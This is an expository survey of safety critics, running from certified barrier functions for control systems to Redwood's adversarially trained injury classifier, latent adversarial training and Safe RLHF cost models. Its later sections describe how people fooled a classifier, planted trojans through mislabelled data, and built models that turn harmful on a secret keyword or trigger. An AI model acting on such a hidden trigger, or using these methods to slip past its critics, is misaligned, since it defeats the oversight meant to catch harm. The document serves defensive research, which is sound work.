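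Qadri and colleagues argue that a constraint inferred from a moderately agile robot also makes a less agile one too cautious. This does not follow if the moderately agile robot can copy every movement of the less agile one. Any path on which the less agile robot can stay safe is then also safe for the moderately agile robot, so the path lies outside the inferred zone. The researchers derived all these predictions about transfer from theory and did not test them by training policies with transferred constraints.

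They suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on how a particular robot moves. Position is such a feature, and training on it alone may have helped Anwar and colleagues' critic work with another body. They also suggest collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, inferring a constraint for each robot, and forbidding only the states that all of these constraints forbid. A state 20 metres from the tree at 10 metres per second would then be allowed, because the car can still stop. With enough variety among the robots, the forbidden region should shrink to little more than the tree itself.

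Qadri and colleagues leave this second remedy to future work, but research on inferred rewards supports the principle. Earlier studies found that a reward transfers to new dynamics if the demonstrations cover sufficiently different ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the number of demonstrations this requires. The method first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate, then requests demonstrations under whichever dynamics would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues prove how many demonstrations are enough for the reward to transfer to any dynamics, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics were available. The proof covers only rewards, so the same number of demonstrations may not be enough to infer a constraint.

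## Safety certificates tested by counterexamples

The safety critics that robots use when learning new tasks only estimate risk. A *safety certificate* is a critic whose output must satisfy a few exact conditions at every state. If those conditions hold, the system provably stays safe forever. Developers can therefore test the critic by searching for a *counterexample*, a state where a condition fails.

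The most common kind for safety is the *barrier certificate*, a function h that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

- Start: h is zero or more at every state where the system can start.
- Unsafe states: h is negative at all of them.
- Step: from any state where h is zero or more, h is still zero or more one step later.

The system starts where h is at least zero, and the step condition keeps h at least zero after every step. Every unsafe state has a negative h, so the system never reaches one. This prevents small risks from adding up over a long run, which can happen when a critic only limits the estimated risk of each action.

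### A certificate for a drifting car

Let x be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, with negative values to the left. At each step the steering halves the distance, and the wind adds a disturbance d of at most 0.4 in either direction:

x′ = 0.5x + d.

The car starts at 0 and is safe as long as x stays between −1 and 1. A natural candidate is h(x) = 1 − |x|, which is 1 at the start and negative outside the safe range. The worst case for the step condition is the edge of the range. From x = 1 the car can reach at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, where h is 0.1, so the certificate holds.

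If weaker steering leaves 70% of the distance at each step, the car can go from 1 to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, where h is −0.1, so the state x = 1 is a counterexample. No other function would work either, because a steady wind takes the car from 0 to 0.4, 0.68, 0.88 and then 1.01, which is unsafe.

A counterexample can also show that a certificate is invalid even when the system is safe. With the original steering, the candidate certificate 0.5 − |x| fails because the car can move from 0.5 to 0.65, although it never leaves its lane.

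### The learner and the verifier

For systems with several state variables, a suitable h is hard to guess, so developers train a neural network to represent it. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, which alternates between two programs. A learner adjusts the network until the conditions hold on a sample of states. A verifier then tests this network, the critic, rather than the primary model, by searching the whole state space for a violation. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and the learner resumes. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists.

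In the car example, suppose the learner can only choose the number c in h(x) = c − |x|, and starts with 0.5. The verifier returns x = 0.5, from which the car can reach 0.65. If the learner raises c to exactly 0.65, the verifier finds that the car can now get from 0.65 to 0.725. c keeps approaching 0.8 without reaching it, so the loop never ends. If the learner instead sets c 0.1 above the position the car can reach each time, c becomes 0.75 and then 0.875. From 0.875 the car can reach only 0.8375, and the verifier finds no more violations.

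How much the learner generalises from each counterexample therefore matters. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) adds random points near each counterexample to the training data, so that the learner corrects the surrounding region as well as the counterexample itself.

### Training without a violation

In *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), Luo and Ma used a learned certificate to keep a policy safe during training. Their method, CRABS, starts from a policy that is safe but earns little reward. It trains a model of the *dynamics* (how each action changes the state) alongside the policy and the certificate, because the dynamics aren't known in advance.

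In each round, the agent first explores by sampling actions from a noisy version of its policy. It takes a sampled action only if the dynamics model predicts that h will stay at zero or above. If no sampled action qualifies, it takes the certified policy's action. CRABS then updates the dynamics model with the new data, trains a certificate for the current policy, and improves the policy's reward while keeping the policy within the certificate's limits.

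Luo and Ma built two of the three conditions into the formula for the certificate:

h(s) = 1 − log(1 + exp(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s).

Here f is the trained network and s₀ is the starting state. The researchers write the function B by hand so that it is close to 0 at typical safe states and above 1 at every unsafe state. At s₀, h is about 1 − log 2 = 0.31, whatever the network has learned. At an unsafe state, h is negative because the logarithm is always positive and B exceeds 1. Training therefore only has to enforce the step condition.

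CRABS searches the states where h is at least zero for the one whose predicted successor has the lowest h, and adjusts the network to remove the violation. It moves a set of candidate states by gradient steps with added noise, which stops them from all gathering at the same spot. Another term in the loss penalizes dropping states that the previous certificate covered.

The dynamics model can be wrong, so the step condition must hold for a set of possible next states. Luo and Ma train several models and use their predictions as that set. Where the models disagree widely, the condition is harder to meet and the certified region shrinks. The region grows as the agent collects data and the models improve.

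They tested CRABS on four balancing tasks with two to four state variables. Three reward the agent for approaching the safety limit. In one, the reward grows as a cart's pole leans further, but the pole must not lean more than 86 degrees. CRABS ran four times on each task without a violation. The comparison methods, which included SQRL and the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, typically committed hundreds of violations before reaching decent rewards. SQRL had also received 40,000 steps of earlier data, including unsafe runs that were not counted. CRABS earned reasonable rewards on every task, though an ordinary reinforcement learner did best on two of them.

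Luo and Ma also tried replacing the learned certificate with a hand-designed function that met the start and unsafe-state conditions but not necessarily the step condition. This version had many violations and earned low rewards.

Zero violations in 16 runs is a strong result but not a proof. The guarantee requires a complete description of the unsafe states, a safe initial policy, and a dynamics model whose predicted set always contains the true next state. Luo and Ma describe learning such a model as an open problem and treat their group of models as a rough substitute. They kept the tasks small because accurate models of larger systems need far more data.

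Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022) argue in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* that assumptions like these limit where such methods can be used. In their method, a second policy edits the first one's actions and learns which states are unsafe only by reaching them. This reduced violations to as few as one in 2,000 steps, even among dense obstacles. But the method can't avoid violations during training, and it has no proven guarantee about the ones that remain.

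### Searching and proving

The guarantee behind CRABS has another gap, because a gradient search can miss a counterexample. If the only violations lie in a band 0.001 wide between −1 and 1, 1,000 random starting points will all miss it 61% of the time. Gradient steps from those points help only if the slope around the band leads towards it.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, closed this gap with an exact solver. They learn a controller together with a *Lyapunov function* V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at a target state, is positive everywhere else, and always falls as the system moves. A system with such a function settles at its target, but it could swing far away first, so stability alone doesn't ensure safety. If every state with V below some level β lies inside the region the solver has checked, however, a system that starts among those states can't leave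 them. The function β − V is then a barrier certificate, provided all those states are safe.

After each round of learning, a solver called dReal searches for a state where V is not positive or not falling. The search excludes a tiny ball around the target, where rounding errors would dominate. If dReal reports that no such state exists, the report is correct, but a state it does find may only come close to violating the conditions. These false alarms do no harm because the states become additional training examples.

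The drawback is computing time. Chang and colleagues report results for four systems, from a pendulum with two state variables to a hovering aircraft with six. The solver took about 760 times as long for a two-link balancing robot, which has four state variables, as for the pendulum. They also had to relax the conditions slightly for the robot and the aircraft to avoid numerical problems in the solver, so the proofs for those two systems cover the relaxed conditions.

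More recent verifiers compute bounds instead of solving exactly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one of the leading tools works. The tool takes a box of states and finds a linear function that is guaranteed to lie below the expression it has to check. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute, and if that minimum meets the condition, so does every state in the box. If not, the tool splits the box and tries again on the smaller boxes, where linear bounds are tighter.

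Without wind, the car follows x′ = 0.5x. We want to prove that V(x) = |x| never rises by more than 0.1 in a step. Over the whole range from −1 to 1, the bounds show only that V is at least 0 before the step and at most 0.5 after it, so they allow a rise of up to 0.5. If we split the range at 0, |x| is a straight line on each half and the bounds are exact. They show that V changes by −0.5|x|, so it never rises.

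The tool still begins with a gradient search, because finding a violation that way avoids computing bounds. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample within the time limit, the result is "inconclusive".

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) compares its bounding method with dReal on the same trained certificates. Each row below covers a different system.

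| Neurons in each hidden layer | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 seconds | 635 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 seconds | 1,820 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 seconds | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 144.7 seconds | Timed out |

In their hardest test, the method had to examine about three million regions and took 36 minutes.

### The largest verified systems

Vertovec and colleagues name two bottlenecks, the size of the network and the number of state variables. Bounds have helped with network size far more than with the number of variables. Halving every variable's range once produces 2ⁿ boxes for n variables, or about a quadrillion for n = 50.

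Standard tests are still small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both include a Lyapunov problem about a drone that moves in only two dimensions. To make verification easier, the problem's organisers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so a proof applies to that network rather than to the original equations.

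Much larger systems can be certified if they have a helpful structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables in about nine minutes and an oscillator network with 13,659 in about thirteen minutes. Both systems are *monotone*, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. For example, extra cars on one stretch of road never lead to fewer cars later on another.

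In a monotone system, the highest corner of a box leads to the highest next state. Simulating one step from that corner therefore gives an upper bound on the next state from anywhere in the box, and the verifier doesn't have to sample the inside. Alavi and colleagues also restrict the certificate to monotone networks, and prove that this excludes no safe system of the kind they study. Their training loss is zero only when all the corner checks succeed, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. If the number of boxes doesn't grow with the number of variables, the number of simulated steps grows only linearly with the number of variables. Verifying the oscillator network took 13,666 simulated steps.

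The method also requires that an unsafe state remain unsafe when any of its variables increases. Traffic that is too dense meets this requirement, but the car in its lane does not, because −1.5 is unsafe and the larger value 0 is safe.

Without this structure, the limits are much tighter. Alavi and colleagues also ran an older counterexample-based method on a model of interacting populations. It finished in 48 seconds with two variables, but with three or more it had not converged after 12 hours. They note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which might extend their approach, but the traffic and oscillator networks were already monotone.

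### When the system or the rule changes

A certificate covers one combination of dynamics and unsafe states, but it tolerates some change. In the car example, the certificate 1 − |x| still holds if the steering leaves up to 60% of the distance instead of 50%, or if the wind adds up to 0.5 instead of 0.4. Beyond either limit the proof fails, and the certificate's output gives no warning.

The same problem arises when the dynamics were never known exactly. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) train one network to model an unknown system and another to find a controller and a Lyapunov function, then check the function with a solver. They also argue theoretically that stability carries over to the real system. This argument is essential because a solver that checks a model can't detect where the model is wrong.

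Replacing the policy changes the dynamics too. The factor of 0.5 in the example comes from the steering, and a new steering program might leave 70% of the distance. A certificate for the old policy therefore doesn't show that the new one is safe, but it can still be used to filter the new policy's actions, as CRABS screens its exploratory actions. The *control barrier functions* that Vertovec and colleagues verify are designed for this. Their condition requires only that some available action keeps the system in the certified region. It doesn't depend on the policy or the reward, so the filter transfers across agents and tasks as long as the physics and the unsafe states remain the same.

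A change in the unsafe states can leave the old certificate valid, require a new one, or make any certificate impossible. If the lane gets wider, the old certificate is still valid but stricter than necessary. If the limits tighten to 0.9, the old certificate fails because it is positive at 0.95, which is now unsafe. The function 0.9 − |x| can replace it, since a car at the new edge moves to 0.85 at most. If the limits tighten to 0.7, no certificate exists, because a steady wind takes the car to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.75. The company would have to improve the steering.

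### Building the constraint into the policy

In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) obtain a safety guarantee without a second network. They place a buffer in front of the unsafe region and force the policy to be *affine* there, so its output is a linear function of the state plus a constant. They then train the policy so that the system never moves closer to the unsafe region while in the buffer.

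Suppose a robot must not go beyond position 1, its policy sets its velocity directly, and the buffer runs from 0.8 to 1. If the policy is affine throughout the buffer and outputs a backward velocity at both ends, it also does so everywhere in between, so checking the two ends is enough. An ordinary network could pass that check and still output a forward velocity somewhere in the middle. With more state variables, the check covers the corners of the buffer. Real dynamics are rarely exactly linear, so Bouvier and colleagues estimate how far they depart from linearity. If that error could add 0.05 to the robot's velocity, the policy must output a backward velocity of at least 0.05 at both ends.

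The method needs only a simulator or robot to query, not equations of motion, and the finished policy runs as fast as an ordinary one. Developers can determine whether a suitable policy exists by solving a linear problem directly. In simulations with an inverted pendulum and a seven-jointed arm, the method enforced the constraint. On the arm, it was also safer and earned more reward than the alternatives.

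The guarantee covers a single affine limit and deterministic dynamics, and holds only after training has succeeded, whereas CRABS aims to prevent violations during training as well. The policy must also directly control the quantity being limited. If the policy set the robot's acceleration instead of its velocity, the robot could enter the buffer too fast to stop before position 1. The constraint is part of the policy's weights, so there is no critic to reuse, and a new policy or limit requires training again.

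## An injury classifier trained against human attackers

A program can search for counterexamples to a safety certificate because the certificate's conditions are exact formulas. No formula defines whether a character in a story is injured, but readers can recognise an injury. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, therefore paid people to search for a critic's failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project.

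The team studies systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic. They assume that people can recognise a catastrophe but can check only tens of thousands of outputs during training, while a system might produce hundreds of millions in use. The critic has to check outputs once training ends. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler distinguishes this problem from judging outputs that are hard for people to assess. The team chose injuries partly because non-experts can identify them.

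### The generator and its filter

The primary model was a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on fan fiction. It received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The constraint was that the new sentence must not introduce an injury to a person or animal, or reveal that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Injuries included illness, death, and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

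The critic, a smaller language model, read all four sentences and gave a score between 0 and 1. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the new sentence and the generator tried again, up to 100 times.

Contractors labelled the training data "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the researchers treated "unsure" as an injury to make the critic cautious. They set the threshold at only about 0.002, so the critic rejected roughly a quarter of harmless sentences. This did not measurably worsen the stories. When contractors compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, those filtered by the final critic won 49.4% of the time (counting ties as half a win), with a margin of error of 0.7 points.

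A false positive does little harm here because the generator can write another sentence. A commercial classifier that refused a quarter of its users' harmless questions would be much less acceptable. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their system's reliability to the strict threshold and leave open whether other tasks would allow one.

### Three rounds of attack

The researchers trained a first critic on ordinary story data, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but received a low score from the critic. In the second, the language model GPT-3 reworded these passages, and the researchers kept the versions that the critic still accepted. In the third, contractors edited passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested alternatives. People labelled the new examples, and the researchers trained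 a new critic after each round.

The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples. Each time, the researchers removed as many ordinary examples as they added, which kept every critic's training set at 166,210 examples. They tested all four critics on 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected | Estimated injuries per 100,000 filtered outputs |
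|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| Handwritten attacks added | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 |
| Reworded attacks added | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 |
| Attacks made with the tool added | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 |

Without a filter, about 2,400 of every 100,000 outputs would have contained an injury. The first critic already removed nearly all of these, and the three rounds of attack made no clear difference on ordinary text.

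Training on the attacks made the critic harder to fool. Contractors without the tool took 20 minutes on average to find a failure in the first critic and 44 minutes in the last. With the tool, the average rose from 13 to 26 minutes. This improvement did not show up in ordinary test accuracy.

The last critic also resisted most passages that had fooled earlier critics. Passages that fooled the last critic worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses were probably old ones that training had not removed.

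Part of the improvement may come from the kind of failure contractors found. They tended to submit borderline cases against the later critics, such as a sentence that only implied that a character's father had died. Two labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. When the researchers themselves attacked the critics, they found more blatant injuries.

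They also tried to train a language model as the attacker. They had no automatic way to tell whether a passage contained an injury, so they rewarded the model for passages on which two critics disagreed. Often the passage was harmless and one critic had wrongly flagged it. The attacker's passages also lacked variety.

### What the team concluded later

The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. They later judged that they had fallen well short and that their first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on randomly sampled text nor eliminated blatant failures. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a character unmistakably dies. The critic gave the passage a 0.1% probability of containing an injury, which was low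 enough to pass.

One cause was that the critic was too small to learn much from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the tool-made passages in a validation set as harmless, although most of them contained injuries. It therefore depended on the very low threshold to catch such passages.

The team also suspected that the critic had learned to recognise signs of the contractors' favourite tactics rather than injuries. They had updated the critic only once while contractors were using the tool to collect training data, so the contractors could keep using a trick that worked. More frequent updates would have forced the contractors to find new tricks. Rewarding contractors for blatant injuries instead of low scores might also have exposed the worst failures.

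The critic mostly failed because it didn't understand the stories it read, and a larger one would probably have understood more of them. The team was more interested in systems that cause harm through competence, so they concluded that a better test would use a catastrophe that only a capable model could cause. They did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since their own choices could explain the result.

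All the ordinary tests used the same generator and the same definition of injury, so they provide little evidence about transfer. The contractors were the closest substitute for a different primary model, and the critic was far less reliable on their writing than on the generator's.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

In the test on ordinary text, the critic missed two of 2,447 injuries, a rate of 0.08%, but its true miss rate even on ordinary text could be considerably higher. If the true rate were 0.26%, the critic would miss 6.3 of the 2,447 injuries on average, and two or fewer only 5% of the time. The upper 95% bound on the miss rate is therefore about 0.26%, more than three times the observed rate.

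The same uncertainty makes it hard to compare critics. If adversarial training had halved a true miss rate of 2 in 2,447, the new critic would miss one injury on average, but it would still miss two or more about a quarter of the time. The test can rule out that the new critic is much worse, but it could easily fail to detect an improvement of this size.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a critic misses fewer than one violation in a million. If the true rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

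n ≈ 3/p.

For p = 1/1,000,000, the developer needs a test with about three million violations and no misses. One miss raises the requirement to about 4.7 million violations. Only 2.4% of the ordinary snippets contained an injury, so a random sample would need about 123 million snippets to include three million injuries. The Redwood team labelled each test snippet at least twice, which would mean about 245 million labels for a sample of that size.

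A developer can instead make claims about the filtered outputs, most of which would be harmless even if the critic missed every violation. Three million outputs without an injury would support a claim of fewer than one injury per million. Ziegler and colleagues estimated 22 injuries per million for their last critic, with a 95% interval from 0 to 56, and warned that the true uncertainty was probably larger.

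Attackers find failures much faster than random sampling does. At 22 injuries per million outputs, a person who read one output every ten seconds would need about 126 hours on average to find one. Contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes. However, the time an attacker needs cannot be converted into a failure rate, because the conversion would depend on the attacker's skill and on how often such passages occur in use.

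Even a long run without failures gives limited assurance if the system will be used for longer than developers tested it. Evan Hubinger considers this case in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which he wrote in 2019 from research at OpenAI. He begins by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n acceptable steps, the probability of at least one failure in the next m steps is then

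m / (n + m + 1).

After three million acceptable steps, the chance of a failure in the next million is 25%. The tests must far outnumber the uses, and both must come from the same distribution. If a disaster requires several failures, the same amount of testing gives more assurance.

### Describing an attack instead of producing it

A primary model may also misbehave only in circumstances that no tester can create. Paul Christiano, who had proposed the injury project, gave the example of a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a mathematical challenge. No one is known to have factored it, so no attacker can show the model the factors during training. Once someone publishes them, the model can check them with one multiplication and start to misbehave.

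Christiano also saw a more general difficulty. Suppose the first failure takes two seconds to find and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The 24th would take more than six months, and doubling the search effort would find only one more failure. The world outside training is far more varied than any search, so it will produce failures the attacker missed.

Hubinger's proposed remedy, *relaxed adversarial training*, makes the attacker's job easier. Instead of producing an input that causes a failure, the attacker can describe a class of inputs, such as "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls this description a *pseudo-input*. An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on the inputs it describes.

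Christiano set two requirements for the descriptions. If the model has a failure, the attacker must be able to easily find a description that covers it. A good model must also be able to pass on every permitted description. The second requirement rules out "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because that description already includes the failure, so no model could pass.

Hubinger would permit such descriptions but weight each one by how likely it is to apply in use. The penalty on the model is then

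max over α of P(α) × P(failure | α),

where α is a description, P(α) is the probability that an input in use fits it, and P(failure | α) is the probability that the model fails on such an input. If there is a 1% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear in an input, and a 50% chance that the model would then fail, the penalty is 0.005. A description that assumes a failure does no damage if failures are very unlikely, because its P(α) is close to zero.

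The difficulty now lies with the overseer, who acts as the critic, rather than with the attacker. Nobody can run the model on the factors of RSA-2048, so the overseer has to predict its behaviour by examining its internals. In Hubinger's scheme the overseer is a person who can consult the model, but an unacceptable model might give misleading help. He suggests relying on an earlier version that developers still trust. If they discover a problem, they could search back through the saved versions for the point where it arose and retrain from just before it.

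For the scheme to succeed, developers must also find a capable model whose good behaviour they can verify. An overseer who can't understand a model should remain uncertain about it, so an opaque model would receive a penalty even if it were harmless. Hubinger considers transparency the central problem and thinks the approach is unlikely to work without much better tools for examining models.

### Attacking internal states

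*Latent adversarial training* makes the attacker's task easier without requiring anyone to interpret the model. A neural network converts its input into lists of numbers, called latent states, and passes them from layer to layer. The attacker is a program that changes these numbers directly, so it doesn't need to find a text that would produce the change, and often no such text exists.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, credit posts by Christiano and Hubinger among others. Let f be the part of the network before the attacked layer and g the part after it. Training then solves

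min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where x is an input, y the correct output, L the loss, θ the network's weights and δ the attacker's change, whose size may not exceed ε. For a passage that contains an injury, the attacker looks for a small δ that makes the critic call the passage harmless. Training then adjusts the weights so that the critic still detects the injury.

Casper and colleagues tested the method on Redwood's injury data, using the same type of critic. They first planted hidden faults (trojans) by adding eight mislabelled passages 250 times each. They then continued training on clean data while perturbing either the numbers that represent the input words or the third of the network's 24 layers. Perturbing the third layer gave a slightly better balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness. On a combined measure of the two, its improvement was 1.1% greater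 than that from perturbing the input for the contractors' attacks, and 1.0% greater for the trojans.

The advantage was much larger, at 68% on a similar measure, for an image classifier facing unfamiliar attacks. Results for text generators were mixed. With one dataset, attacking the input representations removed trojans better than attacking a deeper layer did, and under some settings both methods made a trojan more persistent. The outcome also depended heavily on which layer the researchers attacked.

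The size limit ε is a crude substitute for the probability P(α) in Hubinger's formula. A small change to the latent state may not correspond to anything that will ever occur, and a real attack may cause a large change. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues gave the attacker a more specific aim in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). Each training prompt comes with a harmful and a harmless answer. The attacker changes the model's latent states to make the harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to give the harmless one anyway. The method trains the primary model itself, so no separate critic has to filter its answers.

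On Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, the most effective of six types of attack succeeded 48.8% of the time before training. Ordinary training to refuse harmful requests reduced this to 13.5%. Adding attacks on the input representations and latent states to the training reduced it to 6.8%, but slightly lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge. On the older Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat a defence that searches for actual attack texts on all but one measure, and used over 700 times fewer passes through the network. The researchers could still get harmful answers from the Llama 3 version by hand.

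Another experiment more closely resembled the RSA-2048 problem. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared. They trained these models further without the keyword, using only general examples of harmful text. One model's safety score on prompts with the keyword rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with ordinary training, and to 2.7 when they added latent attacks. Training with latent attacks greatly improved the scores of all five models.

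This is good evidence that developers can weaken a hidden behaviour without being able to trigger it. But the developers knew roughly what the behaviour looked like, and the triggers were simple keywords rather than conditions that a model had developed on its own. All the models had fewer than ten billion parameters.

Latent attacks also did not reliably erase what a model knew. Sheshadri and colleagues tested methods for removing dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking by retraining the models repeatedly on two examples of the removed material. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost performance when the removal method did not use latent attacks and 59.9% when it did.

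Later work has applied the method to other training data and tried to reduce the computation it needs. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) replaces harmful requests with statements about personality. The attacker pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to keep disagreeing. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) implements latent adversarial training by updating a small set of added weights for 500 steps, with 16 steps of search for each attack. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed for both the attack and the defence, and reports a better trade-off between robustness and computation.

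## Cost models in the training of language models

Redwood's injury classifier filtered finished sentences, and the generator was never trained on its outputs. A critic can also shape a language model during training, as safety critics do for robots. The usual setting is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model, which is the policy, is trained to write answers with a high predicted reward.

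When people give a single preference between two answers, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm. A detailed answer to a user who asks how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, and one preference can't record both. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) therefore had crowdworkers rank the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Before ranking the answers, the crowdworkers marked each one as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as financial crime or invasion of privacy.

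The labellers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%), but they still disagreed on about a third of safety judgements.

### A cost with a meaningful zero

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the harm labels train a critic called the cost model, C. For two answers to the same question, let y₁ be the more harmful one and y₂ the other. Each also has a sign s, which is +1 if the labeller marked the answer as harmful and −1 if not. The cost model's loss for the pair is

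−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The first term is small when the more harmful answer has the higher cost. The other two are small when harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below it.

A ranking alone can't support a constraint, because it depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose a harmful answer scores 2 and a harmless one scores 1, so that both are ranked correctly but lie above zero. Subtracting 1.5 from each score leaves the ranking term unchanged and reduces the sum of the two sign terms from 1.44 to 0.95. Training therefore moves the scores to either side of zero, and developers can set a limit relative to that fixed point.

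Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in later rounds. An average allows very safe answers to make up for a harmful one. With a limit of 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 each offset one with a cost of 9.

The Lagrange multiplier λ follows the rule

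ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ,

where α is a step size and J is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The logarithm keeps λ above zero. The policy trains on (R − λC)/(1 + λ), so a large λ changes the balance between help and harm without making the updates larger. A further penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from the model that started the round.

J comes from a moving average of the cost model's own scores. In the codebases that Baelde examined, the environment's recorded costs partly compensated for a critic's mistakes. But no instrument records the harm in a piece of text, so if the cost model misses a type of harm, neither the policy nor the multiplier responds to it.

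### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small assistant built on Meta's LLaMA model. In each of three rounds, they collected answers from the latest version, paid crowdworkers to label them, trained reward and cost models on the labels, and then trained the policy. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest version and added the questions that exposed new weaknesses.

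Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation questions harmful, but only 2.45% of the third-round model's. In pairwise comparisons by people, the third-round model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 and 268 points.

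The first two rounds mainly lowered the predicted cost of answers. In the third, the predicted reward rose while most answers remained harmless, as expected when the multiplier falls once the policy meets its limit.

The fall in harm is strong evidence because it was measured by people rather than by the cost model. However, some evaluation questions came from the same attacks as the training questions, and the method covered only single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

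Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. Penalties of 5 or more made the models less harmful but also less helpful, and penalties of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations. They tested no penalty between 2 and 5, so a well-chosen fixed value might have closed some of the gap.

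### Critics that use written rules

Safe RLHF combines all 14 categories of harm into one number, so changing the rules for one category requires new labels and a new cost model. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions and can search the web. Its critic, a rule model, takes a conversation and the text of one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule.

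To collect training data, the researchers gave each participant one rule and asked them to make the chatbot break it. This produced examples that people rarely found when they looked for harm in general. Labellers also agreed more often about whether an answer broke a specific rule than about whether it was "harmful".

Glaese and colleagues used 538 conversations to compare the rule model with a general classifier that isn't given the rules, testing how well each detected whether a conversation broke any rule. The rule model gave a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable conversation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the general classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The test set contained only about 160 conversations, and its rules were the ones used in training.

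Sparrow's training reward adds a preference score to the average of the rule scores, after putting both on a similar scale, and uses no Lagrange multiplier. An average can understate one serious violation. If an answer certainly follows 22 rules but has only a 1% chance of following the 23rd, its average before rescaling is still 0.96. To choose among several finished answers, Sparrow uses a geometric mean instead, which is 0.82 in this example.

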